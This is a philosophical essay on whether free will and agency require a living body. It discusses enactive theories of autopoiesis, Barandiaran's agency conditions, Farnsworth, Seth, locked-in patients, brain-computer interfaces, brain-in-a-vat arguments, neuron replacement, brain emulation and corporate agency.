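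The second result is evidence against the idea that vulnerability by itself leads to care. Both agents could die, but neither helped until the researchers gave it a stake in the other's survival. The researchers also measured only behaviour, so the results can't show whether the agents felt anything. Christov-Moore and colleagues think that simulated environments can reproduce the essential features of embodiment. If those features are enough for caring, a program in a simulated world might care without a physical body.

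### Whether a low battery matters to the robot

In one sense, things can already go well or badly for the delivery robot, since it avoids routes that would leave its battery below 10%. Grey Walter's tortoises likewise returned to their hutch to recharge. But engineers chose the 10% limit. They could reverse the rule so that the robot chose routes that would drain its battery completely, and it would follow the new rule just as steadily. Nothing about the robot itself seems to make one rule better for it than the other.

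Beaulieu and Kriegman think that running flat does a phone no harm, and that rewarding a machine with energy wouldn't make the energy matter to it. A computer given electricity only when it did something useful would not learn to work for it, because nothing in the computer's organisation makes it act to obtain energy. Researchers have built robots that can be damaged, and some can change shape to recover an ability after an injury. But Beaulieu and Kriegman think that such machines, in general, only withstand what happens to them and do not actively secure the conditions they need to keep going. If so, the fourth premise is true of present robots, though engineers might change that.

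Christov-Moore and colleagues are less clear about whether a flat battery counts as a terminal state. They first say that an agent can't recover from a terminal state through an outside reset, which would rule out a flat battery that a technician can recharge. They later say that a state is terminal from the agent's own point of view if the agent can do nothing to escape it, even if someone else can repair the agent. By that standard, a robot with a flat battery is in a terminal state, and so is a patient whose heart has stopped, even if a doctor restarts it.

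The patient shows that permanence can't be what makes harm matter. If doctors could reverse every injury and every death, people would still care about pain, fear and losing time with those they love. A robot that could die permanently might not care whether it did, and a soap bubble doesn't care about bursting even though it can burst only once. So vulnerability isn't enough for caring. This is compatible with the third premise, which is only that vulnerability is necessary.

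The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives a reason to think that feeling requires more than regulated variables. He argues that the brain constantly predicts the state of the body in order to keep it alive, and that emotions and moods are how we experience this regulation. In an organism, the regulation extends down to single cells, each of which must keep renewing its own materials and energy supply. A computer's program is separate from what keeps its hardware running, so the program can run on another machine. Seth doubts that we can separate what a brain does from what it is made of in the same way. He compares a simulated brain to a simulated storm, which doesn't make anything wet. He considers it a serious possibility that feeling requires life, but doesn't claim to have proved it.

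If he is right, the delivery robot's battery limit only imitates a need, and adding many more regulated variables would only imitate more needs. His view supports a stronger version of the third premise, that only a living body can feel.

A functionalist will ask what metabolism contributes to feeling. Metabolism might contribute by constantly threatening the system with breakdown and forcing it to regulate itself, but a machine made of other materials could face the same threat and respond in the same way. If metabolism contributes something beyond what it does, Seth needs to explain what that is and how anyone could detect it. The functionalist can also respond to the storm example by pointing out that a simulated calculator really does add, even though a simulated storm isn't wet. The example helps Seth only if feeling is more like wetness than like addition, which is what he and the functionalist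 disagree about.

Seth could answer that everything we confidently believe to have feelings is alive. That is some evidence for his view, but all of those things also have nervous systems and evolved by natural selection, so we can't tell from this which of these features feeling requires. Plants and bacteria regulate themselves and can die, yet few people think they feel fear. Being alive and self-regulating doesn't seem to be enough for feeling, and a functionalist can hope that engineers will one day build whatever else is needed into a machine.

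## Whether goals of one's own require a living body

A bacterium probably feels nothing, but some biologists and philosophers think that it has a goal of its own and that no present robot does. The bacterium must keep producing itself or it will die, so some things are good for it and others bad, whatever anyone else wants. A robot's goals come from its makers. If free will requires goals of one's own, and only a living body can supply them, then robots lack free will however well they reason.

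Cells look as if they want things. The John Templeton Foundation (2023) describes a film biologist David Rogers made through a microscope in the late 1950s, in which a human immune cell chases a zigzagging bacterium among red blood cells and engulfs it. But people also see desires in triangles moving around a screen, and the Foundation admits that biologists have no widely accepted theory of what agency is or how it arises. To find out whether a cell really has a goal, we have to look at how it works.

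### How a cell makes itself

A single cell is the standard example of autopoiesis. Nutrients enter through its membrane, and chemical reactions turn them into new molecules. Some speed up the reactions, and others replace worn parts of the membrane, which keeps the molecules close enough together to react. If the reactions stopped, the membrane would decay, and if the membrane burst, the molecules would drift apart and the reactions would stop. These processes determine where the cell ends and what it needs, without anyone outside it having to decide.

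Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argued that autopoiesis, the process by which a cell produces itself, is not enough for the cell to have goals. A cell either produces itself or it doesn't, so autopoiesis can explain why death is bad for it, but not how things could get better or worse for it while it lives. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, a system's ability to register that it is nearing the limit of what it can survive and to turn back in time.

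Suppose two cells each hold 30 units of sugar, use 2 units a minute and die if their supply falls below 10. The first keeps producing itself normally for ten minutes and then dies. The second detects the drop after three minutes, at 24 units, and swims to where there is more sugar. The shortage is equally dangerous for both cells, but only the second responds to it.

Some people who accept autopoiesis don't think it gives cells purposes. *Living systems* compares the enactive approach with that of Maturana, who devised the idea of autopoiesis with Varela. Maturana thought purposes belong to an observer's description of a cell and not to the cell. Varela later changed his mind, and most enactive theorists followed him. Di Paolo and Thompson point out that enactive theory has since extended the original idea and perhaps departed from it.

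Barrett complains that these changes have left the nature of value unclear. In the original theory, the need to survive ruled out only what would kill a cell. It is hard to see how such a need could make one safe option better than another. Adaptivity helps, because it lets a cell treat some safe conditions as worse than others, but Barrett thinks the ambiguity remains. The problem is greater for humans, since the woman in the coffee shop will survive whether she takes the wallet or leaves it.

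### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned these ideas into a definition. They started with the everyday notion that an agent does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in some environment, and drew three conditions from it.

- *Individuality:* the system itself determines what belongs to it and what belongs to its surroundings.
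- *Interactional asymmetry:* the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
- *Normativity:* the system regulates what it does by a norm that it generates, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

The individuality condition excludes things that are a unit only because someone else treats them as one. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a workplace because a person uses them together. Barandiaran and colleagues think robots are usually units in much the same way, because their parts are fixed together and the whole does a job that its designer finds useful. They argue that if every individual needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This shows that some individuals must distinguish themselves, but not that every agent must.

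Asymmetry is harder to define. An agent can't just be whatever supplies the energy for a movement, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor can we always find the agent by measuring which side influences the other more. Gravity and air act in the same way on someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it, and the two differ only for a split second at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest instead that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment interact. They write this as three equations:

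- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that constrain how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, because each side's state affects how the other changes. The last equation is asymmetrical, because for some period T the agent's own state changes p, one or more of the conditions in Q. When the diver pushes off with her legs, for example, she goes from solid ground to free fall. A person whose foothold crumbles goes through the same change but doesn't cause it. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that scientists often have to choose what to treat as a condition and what to treat as part of the agent's state, so the equations don't yet give an objective test.

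The normativity condition explains why the tremors of Parkinson's disease are not actions. They come from an individual but don't follow any norm of hers. A kitten warmed by its mother isn't acting either, because although the warmth meets the kitten's needs, the mother provides it.

### The bacterium and the robot

A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient is the definition's clearest example. It registers only how the sugar concentration changes as it moves, and it adjusts how often its flagella, the threads that propel it, reverse their rotation. On average, this takes it towards more sugar. Barandiaran and colleagues specify that the swimming depends on the cell's metabolism. Without this detail the example would be weaker, because a fixed sensor might send the cell towards sugar regardless of its needs. That would be more like a reflex, and they leave open how reflexes fit their definition.

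The table compares the bacterium with a robot that drives to its charger when its battery is low. The entries for the robot apply their general remarks about machines.

| | Bacterium | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Individuality** | Yes, it produces and repairs itself | No, a factory made its parts, and they last just as well when it is switched off |
| **Asymmetry** | Yes, it powers and steers its own swimming | In part, because it steers itself but follows a rule that engineers wrote |
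| **Normativity** | Yes, it needs the sugar to keep producing itself | No, engineers chose when it should turn back |

The verdict on the robot is open to doubt, because its driving and charging seem to fit the full definition of an individual. That definition requires a network of processes, each of which depends on another and supports another, so that any one of them alone would run down. The robot needs charge to drive, and it has to drive to the charger to get it. A flat battery would end both processes, whatever battery level the engineers had chosen for turning back.

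Barandiaran and colleagues could exclude the robot by requiring the network to produce its own parts. But they don't restrict their definition to metabolism, because they want it to cover other things that sustain themselves, such as habits and patterns of brain activity. They say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. So they must either accept that some simple machines come close to being agents or say more about what kind of self-maintenance counts.

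### Farnsworth's Kantian wholes

Free will requires more than agency, so a theory of agency can't by itself explain why robots lack free will. In *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, the biologist Farnsworth (2017) argues that a free being needs a self, at least two options that it could actually carry out, and a way of choosing between them that isn't random. To choose, it must use a model of itself to predict where each option would lead, then judge the results by a goal that it generates internally.

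Farnsworth thinks that computers could do the predicting and comparing, but that present robots lack a self because they are not Kantian wholes. A Kantian whole, named after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, is a system in which the existence of each part depends on the existence of the whole. Chemistry has a precise form of this idea, called an autocatalytic set. Suppose a pond contains plenty of two simple molecules, *a* and *b*, which can join to make either *ab* or *ba*. If *ab* speeds up the production of *ba*, and *ba* speeds up the production of *ab*, then the two products keep each other in existence, using only raw materials from the pond. A living cell contains a far larger autocatalytic set, and it also makes the membrane that holds the set together.

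A Mars rover is not such a whole, even though it can drive around by itself, because people gathered its materials, assembled and programmed it, and gave it its goal. Farnsworth concludes that the rover is a tool, like a sophisticated hammer. The rover and its human design team together do seem to meet his condition.

This comes closest to the direct embodiment claim. If the obstacle isn't computational, two systems could make decisions in exactly the same way, yet only the one that makes itself would be free. That is hard to reconcile with Farnsworth's later paper, *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*. There he says that an algorithm could represent all the behaviour of *Stentor*, a single-celled organism, and that electronic circuits could in principle run it. He also holds that an organism's identity lies in the information it embodies, not in its material.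 If so, it is puzzling that a system's freedom should depend on who made its circuits.

Farnsworth requires self-construction because of Galen Strawson's argument that nobody can be truly responsible without being responsible for what they are. He hopes that a being that builds itself can meet this demand, but living things meet it only in part. Every bacterium alive today came from a parent cell, which supplied its first membrane and its genes. Farnsworth also accepts that the highest goal of any agent, including a human, comes from chance, natural selection or design, and never from the agent's own choice. So if the rover were unfree just because it didn't choose its highest goal, the woman would be unfree too.

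Farnsworth also counts the levels of goals that operate within an agent. The system that steers a bacterium towards sugar has one level, because it can't choose the settings that guide the pursuit. "Deep" free will requires at least two levels, which he thinks most or all vertebrates probably have. On this account a trout may have deep free will, even though people don't hold trout responsible for what they do. His notion is therefore much broader than the control that responsibility is commonly thought to require.

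### Evolution and settling what happens

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell gives a more gradual account in *Free Agents* (2023). Early organisms that responded usefully to food and danger survived, so natural selection built reasons for acting into how organisms work. Nervous systems later let animals compare possible actions before trying them, and humans became able to think about their own motives. Mitchell also argues that the laws of physics leave the future partly open, which allows an organism to influence what happens through its own organisation.

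Mitchell's account moves from life to freedom in stages, which makes it more plausible than a simple appeal to metabolism. But most of his explanation of human free will lies in the later stages, which consist of mental capacities such as comparing options and examining one's motives. Evolution may explain how humans got these capacities, but there may be other ways to get them, and anyone who thinks otherwise needs a further argument.

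In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), the philosopher Helen Steward argues that even ordinary animal action is incompatible with determinism. She thinks that when a cat jumps onto a wall, the cat settles at that moment whether its body will move.

1. An animal that acts settles, at the time, what some part of its body will do.
2. If determinism is true, earlier events had already settled this.
3. So if determinism is true, no animal acts.
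4. Animals do act.
5. So determinism is false.

Most people will find premise 4 obvious, but it is strange to draw a conclusion about physics from watching a cat. If physicists established determinism tomorrow, we would probably still say that cats jump onto walls, and conclude that settling something doesn't require an open future. List's idea that alternatives exist at the level of agents is one way to express this.

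Steward holds that an agent moves its own body and has at least a simple point of view, with wants and perceptions. A robot whose program and inputs fixed every movement in advance would not settle how it moves. Adding a source of chance would leave its movements open, but chance would then settle them instead of the robot. Steward responds to this problem for animals by saying that the whole animal has a power over its parts. It isn't clear why only a living thing could have such a power, and a robot with a point of view and suitable indeterminism in its hardware would be hard for her to rule out as an agent.

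### Language models as agents

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*, apply the three conditions to systems such as ChatGPT and conclude that a language model is not an autonomous agent. The model fails the individuality condition because its activity doesn't produce it or even directly affect it. It doesn't generate its own norms or goals, and it only partly meets the asymmetry condition because it isn't the lasting source of its interactions with people.

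They describe a language model as more like a library that talks. It can take part in a conversation that has a purpose without having a purpose itself. But they also think it changes human agency more than earlier tools did. Someone might begin a sentence, read the model's suggested ending and decide it is what she meant. The model has then helped to form her intention, whereas a hammer only helps a person carry out an intention she already has.

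The paper dates from 2024, and Barandiaran and Almendros revised it in March 2026. Their point about asymmetry has become the weakest of the three, since software agents can now work on a task for hours without further prompting. The ability to work longer doesn't address the other two points. A software agent that had to earn money to rent the computers it ran on would be a more interesting case, because it would shut down if it earned too little for a few months. Like the robot with its charger, it would depend on its own activity to keep running but wouldn't produce its own parts.

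van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a different threshold. In their model, three things always influence an agent's actions and goals: the history it can access, the range of things it has learned to do, and its environment. The agent's actions and goals then change these in turn. Nothing in this model requires an agent to make its own body. Disagreements about whether a language model could become an agent are therefore partly disagreements about whether self-production matters, and studying the model more closely won't resolve them.

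### From being alive to being free

Bacteria meet all three of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions but don't have free will, so life may be necessary for free will but isn't enough for it. Anyone who thinks life is necessary has to show that a being with all the woman's other capacities would still lack something if it weren't alive. The suggestion here is that it would lack goals of its own.

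The goals people pursue most freely often have little to do with staying alive. A prisoner on hunger strike acts against her metabolic needs, and many people would regard her protest as an especially clear case of free will. If the only goals that were truly her own came from her metabolism, her protest would be a kind of malfunction.

Enactive theorists don't accept that conclusion. Barandiaran and colleagues allow norms that come from other things a person sustains, such as her habits, the coherence of her behaviour and her psychological stability. The prisoner might then be protecting her identity as someone who doesn't give in. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, likewise traces a path from self-maintaining protocells, simple precursors of living cells, to human autonomy. He argues that in such systems actions replace mere events and goals replace the equilibria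 towards which physical systems settle.

Allowing habits to generate norms makes the theory a much better account of human beings, but it weakens the case against robots, because a machine might have a self-sustaining pattern of habits without being alive. Barandiaran and colleagues see this as an opportunity for robotics. Human habits grew out of bodily needs and still depend on a living brain, and a defender of the living body could cite this in reply. But it only explains how humans came to have such norms and doesn't show that nothing else could have them.

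### Whose standard?

Suppose the delivery robot could change its own goals. It detects that running down to 10% wears out its battery, so it starts turning back at 20% instead. The engineers' original choice no longer determines when it turns back, and it seems odd to still treat that choice as a reason to deny that the robot's goals are its own.

Enactivists reply that a goal can be revised only by some standard. The robot prefers 20% because a longer-lasting battery will let it deliver more parcels, and the engineers gave it the aim of delivering parcels. It could revise that aim too, but only by appealing to another, and sooner or later it would reach one that the engineers installed. An organism doesn't have this problem, they argue, because its most basic standard comes from its own need to stay alive.

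This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the ability to revise goals settles the matter by itself, but it doesn't describe how people usually revise their goals. If the woman gives up stealing, it is probably because she has come to value honesty, not because theft threatens her metabolism.

A promising test of whether a standard is someone's own is whether it fits with the other things she values and would survive her honest reflection. Both conditions concern her mind. A robot that only ever checked its aims against the number of parcels delivered would fail this test, but a machine with many values that it could weigh against each other might pass. Two other tests are less promising. No human would have a standard of her own if she had to choose it from nothing. Requiring only that the standard arise from the way she maintains herself would include bacteria, so it would not help explain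 free will.

Where a goal came from could still matter if a designer had built the robot so that it always approved, on reflection, of whatever served the designer. But the case of Ernie, whose zygote a goddess designed, raises the same worry about a human. The objection would therefore be to that kind of control, not to the lack of a living body.

### Organisms that people make and machines that repair themselves

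Some systems already have features of both organisms and artefacts. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that they had put a chemically made genome into a bacterial cell, which then grew and divided under the control of that genome. They used an existing cell, so they hadn't created life from scratch. Other laboratories are trying to assemble simple cells from nonliving chemicals. If one of them succeeds, the resulting cell will have been made by people, but it will then produce its own parts and depend on its own activity.

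By Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, such a cell could be an agent just as a natural bacterium is, despite its artificial origin, though it would have no more free will than the bacterium. Farnsworth also leaves open the possibility of synthetic robots with free will. On both accounts, present robots fall short because of how they are organised, not because people made them.

Machines are less able than cells to build themselves. Beaulieu and Kriegman point out that even robots that can recover from an injury by changing shape or reattaching their parts can't yet grow new structures. John von Neumann's self-replicating automata copy themselves, but only as patterns in a simulated world, and Farnsworth notes that a human programmer has to make the first copy.

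Suppose engineers gave the delivery robot a workshop where it melted down scrap and cast itself new wheels, but its way of choosing routes stayed the same. It would be very surprising if this made its next choice of route free. An enactive theorist could fairly answer that making wheels isn't enough, because self-maintenance has to include the robot's decision-making system and shape what the robot treats as important. But a robot rebuilt in that way would decide differently and have different aims, so the case could no longer show that two beings with the same mental states differ in free will because only one of them makes itself.

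## Cases in which mind and body come apart

A robot that rebuilt its own decision-making system would change in both mind and body. A better test of whether free will depends on having a body would change one and keep the other the same. Paralysis and brain implants already do this for parts of the body, and philosophers have imagined more extreme cases, such as a brain with no body at all.

### People who can barely move

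People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but can hardly move. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, attribute it to damage in the brainstem. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys control of the muscles, can also lead to this state. Many people in it can still communicate by moving their eyes or blinking.

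For *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life* (2019), Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues visited 19 locked-in people with ALS in Poland. Most answered by blinking or looking at letters on a screen, and interviews took three to four hours. Seventeen had a breathing tube in the windpipe and a feeding tube in the stomach. All 17 said that, if choosing again, they would have both, and five would have the breathing tube straight away instead of trying a mask first. The other two people had refused the tubes and stood by that decision.

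These people compared options that mattered a great deal to them, and some would now choose differently, which is good evidence that they can weigh reasons. The interviews are weaker evidence of what most locked-in people want, because the researchers contacted the carers of 103 patients but interviewed only 19. Polish law also offers no way to stop this kind of ventilation, so nobody could act on a change of mind.

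Locked-in people differ on whether they want to be kept alive. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports a survey of 65 locked-in people in which 72% of respondents said they were happy, but 58% would not want to be resuscitated if their hearts stopped, and 7% wanted euthanasia.

Paralysis may also change what a person values. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* cites a study in which 35.8% of healthy people said they would want treatment withdrawn if they were locked in, and suggests that patients often change their view of what makes a good life. So the mind doesn't stay entirely the same in these cases, but someone whose values change can still make choices based on the new ones.

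Some people lose even their eye movements. Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, point out that nobody can then tell from their behaviour whether they are conscious. Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues (2022), in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*, used electrodes in the brain to let one such patient spell out words. The patient could probably already decide things, such as whether to forgive a relative, and the electrodes let other people find out what the patient had decided.

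### Acting through a machine

*Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) describes Casey Harrell, a climate campaigner with ALS. Electrodes in his brain pick up signals when he tries to speak, and a computer turns them into words. He communicated more than 1.9 million words this way in nearly two years. If he insulted a colleague through the computer, she could blame him just as if he had used his own voice, unless the computer had picked the wrong word. The device in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* got about one word in 40 wrong.

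Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) also studied how it feels to act through such a device, in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*. Their participant was a man whose spinal injury had paralysed his hands. An implant read his attempts to move his right hand, and a computer carried them out by stimulating the muscles in his forearm. In some trials the researchers made the hand do the opposite of what he had attempted, such as closing when he tried to open it. They could also show him a virtual hand that made the correct or incorrect movement. The table gives the percentage of trials in which he said that he had generated the movement.

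| | He felt the right movement | He felt the wrong movement |
|---|---|---|
| **He saw the right movement** | 100% | 52.2% |
| **He saw the wrong movement** | 68.9% | 7.6% |

Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, also found that mismatches weakened people's feeling of control over what such a machine did. So feedback, including from the body, contributes to the sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling one's actions.

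However, the man's feeling of control varied even when his actual control apparently did not. When sight and touch conflicted, he sometimes felt in control and sometimes didn't, even though the combination of feedback was the same and the machine treated his commands in the same way each time. Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, found that the rhythm of activity in his motor cortex during the half-second before the movement helped to predict whether he would say he felt in control.

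Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, separated a man's intentions from his movements. He squeezed a ball whenever he felt like it and used a clock to report when he had intended to squeeze. In some trials, the researchers switched off the muscle stimulation that moved his hand, so it stayed still. He still reported an intention, but placed it about 0.2 seconds earlier than in trials where his hand moved. In other trials, they made his hand close when he had not intended it to.

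These trials come very close to holding the body fixed while varying the mind. The man's hand closed in the same way each time, but only some of the movements were his actions. If the researchers had made his hand close on somebody's wallet, he would not have stolen it. EPFL's *Primary motor cortex and free will* (2025) connects these results with free will, but it made no difference when the man squeezed the ball, just as it made no difference when people pressed the button in the breathing experiments.

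It is less clear whether users accept responsibility for what their brain-computer interfaces do. For *What is it like to use a BCI?*, Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020) interviewed nine users. According to *Consent in flux*, they tended to blame themselves when the machine made an error, and one got cross with herself for not concentrating. But *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* reports that users apparently tend to deny responsibility for unsuccessful or harmful actions. It also describes a German survey that found strong support for holding users responsible. Neither tendency among users shows who is responsible, since users can wrongly blame themselves for a computer's mistake or make excuses for their own.

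This evidence counts strongly against the view that free will requires bodily movement, but not against the view that it requires a living body, because everyone in these studies had one. Locked-in people digest food, fight infections and can feel pain, and an interface works only because living neurons send it signals.

### A brain in a vat

Philosophers remove the rest of the living body by imagining that surgeons take out the woman's brain, keep it alive in a vat and connect its nerves to a computer, which sends it exactly the signals that her body used to send. Many people find it obvious that her experiences would not change. If so, her mind needs only her brain, and the body just keeps the brain supplied.

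Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, think this seems obvious only because people haven't considered what the vat would have to do.

1. *Keep the brain alive.* The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but accounts for 20% of the energy the body gets from oxygen. Active areas need extra blood immediately, so the vat must respond to each area from moment to moment. It must also adjust the supply of sugar, which the brain normally controls partly through hormones from the adrenal glands.
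2. *Let the brain regulate the vat.* Much of the brain's activity starts within the brain and helps to monitor and regulate the body. To keep this activity going, the vat must give the brain something to regulate.
3. *Supply the senses.* When the woman moves her eyes, the signals in her optic nerves change. The vat must match the signal in every fibre to her brain's own commands, without disturbing the life support.

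Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that a vat that could do all this would be a substitute body. They add that if the brain processes behind consciousness can't continue without a body, we have reason to think that the body is part of what consciousness consists in. *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (Thompson and Cosmelli, 2011) states the conclusion more firmly, claiming that consciousness requires a living body and not just activity inside the skull.

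Cosmelli and Thompson are persuasive about how complicated the vat would be. Their argument is weaker when it moves from the claim that consciousness needs a body to the claim that the body is part of consciousness, and Adams and Aizawa's objection about the heart and kidneys applies here. They could reply that brain and body constantly change each other, so no one can alter either on its own. But they also admit that scientists have no clear way to separate what causes consciousness from what constitutes it. That is as much a problem for anyone who is sure that the rest of the body is included as for anyone who assumes that the brain is enough. Hanna, in *Minding the Body*, also rejects the assumption that consciousness is entirely neural until someone proves that it extends into the world, because he thinks it is essentially embodied.

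Even if Cosmelli and Thompson are right, the substitute body may not need to be flesh. They require it to regulate the matter and energy passing through it and to control its own interactions with the world. If pumps, sensors and artificial glands could do that, the woman's brain would be in much the same position as Monroe's cyborg, and an artificial body would be good enough for a human mind.

### Whether any host counts as a body

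McKeown and Lawrence (2021) take opposite sides in *Does a Mind Need a Body?* but agree about more than they seem to. McKeown argues that everything that exists is physical, so a mind must exist in something physical and therefore needs a body. He admits that not everything physical seems to be a body (air doesn't, for example), but replies that nobody is entitled to say exactly what isn't one.

Lawrence accepts that a mind needs some physical host, but denies that it needs any particular one. He compares the body to a wire: a different alloy might weaken the signal slightly, but it would still arrive. He argues that a brain in a vat would still have experiences, though it would receive information through chemicals and electronics instead of eyes and ears. McKeown answers that Lawrence has conceded the argument by accepting that a mind needs a host. Lawrence replies that if every host counts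 as a body, the word is too vague to be useful.

Lawrence is right about this. McKeown's sense of "body" amounts to physical realisation, which machines have too. But Lawrence's comparison with a wire leaves out most of what Cosmelli and Thompson describe. A body regulates the brain's chemistry as well as passing on information.

Lawrence also argues that embodiment can't be fundamental to the mind because it changes so easily. Someone who looks at a rubber hand while an experimenter strokes her own hidden hand may feel the touch in the rubber one. Snooker players come to feel the cue as part of the arm. This argument doesn't work, because people can need something even if it varies. They can live on very different diets, but they all have to eat. Similarly, the person who feels a touch in a rubber hand still has a living body.

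### Replacing neurons with chips

In 1995, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that experience doesn't require living tissue. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input just as the neurons did. She goes on talking and behaving as before.

1. Suppose that, once every neuron is gone, she experiences nothing.
2. Then her experience either vanished at a single replacement or faded along the way.
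3. It is hard to believe that one tiny chip could make all her experience vanish.
4. If it faded, there was a time when she saw only a faint pink but sincerely insisted that she saw bright red. She would have been thinking clearly and yet been wrong about almost everything she experienced.
5. That is hard to believe too, so she probably keeps her experience.

Critics reply that step 4 of the argument assumes functionalism by taking for granted that a brain that still works the same way still thinks clearly. Someone who believes that thought itself needs living neurons will say that the woman's understanding fades with her experience, so nobody is left to be sincerely mistaken. Searle described another possibility, in which a patient goes blind during the replacement and hears his own voice announce, against his will, that he can see.

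Chalmers argues that, given the laws of nature, the same fine-grained organisation always comes with the same experience, not that experience is nothing but function. But his argument relies on function to preserve clear thinking, so people who reject a functional account of thought have little reason to accept his conclusion.

Cosmelli and Thompson's evidence also makes it harder to imagine replacing neurons with chips. Neurons release substances that widen nearby blood vessels, for instance, so a chip that copied only their electrical signals would disturb the living cells around it. Engineers might copy the chemical effects too, but the "function" of a neuron would then include much of what the enactive theorist means by the body.

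Free will might fade more easily than experience, since it plausibly comes in degrees and people can be wrong about how much they have. A defender of the direct embodiment claim could say that the woman gradually loses her freedom as chips replace her brain cells, even though her mind stays the same. But she would deliberate, care about her daughter and resist temptation exactly as she did before the surgery, and it is difficult to say what she would have lost. Her heart, skin and gut would also still be alive, so this thought experiment tests only whether free will requires a living brain.

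### A copied brain in a simulated body

Whole-brain emulation would remove all the living tissue at once. In a passage Lawrence quotes, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom describe it as scanning a brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. Lawrence imagines someone who walks away from the scanner while her copy wakes up inside a machine. The two minds are identical for an instant, then diverge because they receive different inputs. Lawrence assumes that the copy has experiences, so his example can't show that it would have them.

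If Cosmelli and Thompson are right, engineers would have to model glands, blood and muscles as well as neurons. Suppose they do, and the woman's copy wakes up in a simulated coffee shop with a simulated heart that beats faster when she sees a wallet. Seth and the functionalist would disagree about whether this heart could help her feel anything, just as they disagree about simulated brains.

Ward (2025) asks in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* whether a virtual body would be enough for an AI system to be a person. He suggests that bodies may matter because they help a being form a concept of itself and of where it ends and the world begins. Animals, for example, have to distinguish changes they cause by moving from changes that happen anyway. An agent could learn this with a simulated body. The woman's copy would not need to learn it, because she would already have the woman's concept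 of herself. If this is why bodies matter, they help produce certain minds without having to be part of them.

### An artificial mind in a human body

For the opposite case, suppose a computer replaces the brain in a living human body and runs the delivery robot's program. The body breathes, heals and walks to each address by the route the program selects. It is as alive as the woman's body, but it would be very odd to blame it for taking the wrong road.

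Suppose that the computer runs a richer program, with every belief, feeling and value the woman has. Engineers then move the computer to a robot body, keeping its mental states the same. The direct claim implies that it could lose its free will in the move. That seems arbitrary, because the computer would have the same reasons for acting and the same ability to act on them. A defender of the indirect claim would object that the move must change the computer's mind, since it could no longer feel hunger or a racing heart. That may be true, but then the engineers have not kept its mental states the same.

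### Corporations

A corporation has no single body. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that such groups can still be agents, partly because a group's views can differ from those of most of its members. For example, suppose a company's policy is to recall a product if it is dangerous and the company can afford the recall. Its three directors vote as follows.

| | Is the product dangerous? | Can we afford a recall? | Should we recall it? |
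|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Director B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict the policy. To be consistent, the company might decide by the votes on danger and cost, and so recall a product that two of its three directors would not recall. Its decision then depends on how it combines its directors' judgments, not just on how many of them favour the recall.

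This makes it plausible that an agent doesn't need one body of its own. It is much weaker evidence about whether an agent needs living bodies, since the directors all have them. Ward mentions that the law treats companies as persons, but that doesn't settle the question, because lawmakers may have done so just for convenience. A company run entirely by software would be a better test, though its mental states, if it had any, would still be very unlike the woman's.

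### Whether the mental states can stay the same

The table shows what follows from each claim, if the bodily feature that matters is being alive.

| Case | Mental-state claim | Direct embodiment claim | Indirect embodiment claim | Do the verdicts differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Locked-in person** | Free to decide | Free to decide | Free to decide | No |
| **Interface user** | Free | Free | Free | No |
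| **Brain in a vat** | Free if its mental states survive | Free only if a living brain is enough | Free only if the vat can sustain the same states | **Possibly** |
| **Chips in place of neurons** | Free if the states survive | Free only if the rest of the living body is enough | Free only if the chips can sustain the same states | **Possibly** |
| **Emulation with a simulated body** | Free if it has the right states | Not free, whatever its states | Not free, because it lacks some of the states | **Yes** |
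| **Artificial mind in a human body** | Free if it has the right states | Free if it has the right states | Free if the body helps to give it the right states | **Only about the same mind in a robot** |
| **Corporation** | Free if it has the right states | Not free, unless its members' bodies count | Not free, unless its members can supply the states | **Yes** |

If the mental states are the same, none of these cases gives a reason to believe the direct claim, though it could still be true. The emulation is the clearest test. Suppose a critic grants that the woman's copy understands what theft is, took someone's money because she wanted it, could have held back, and feels guilty. If he still says she isn't free because she isn't alive, he has to explain what life would add. Most people who feel that an emulation could not be free probably doubt that it would feel or understand anything, which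 is a doubt about its mind.

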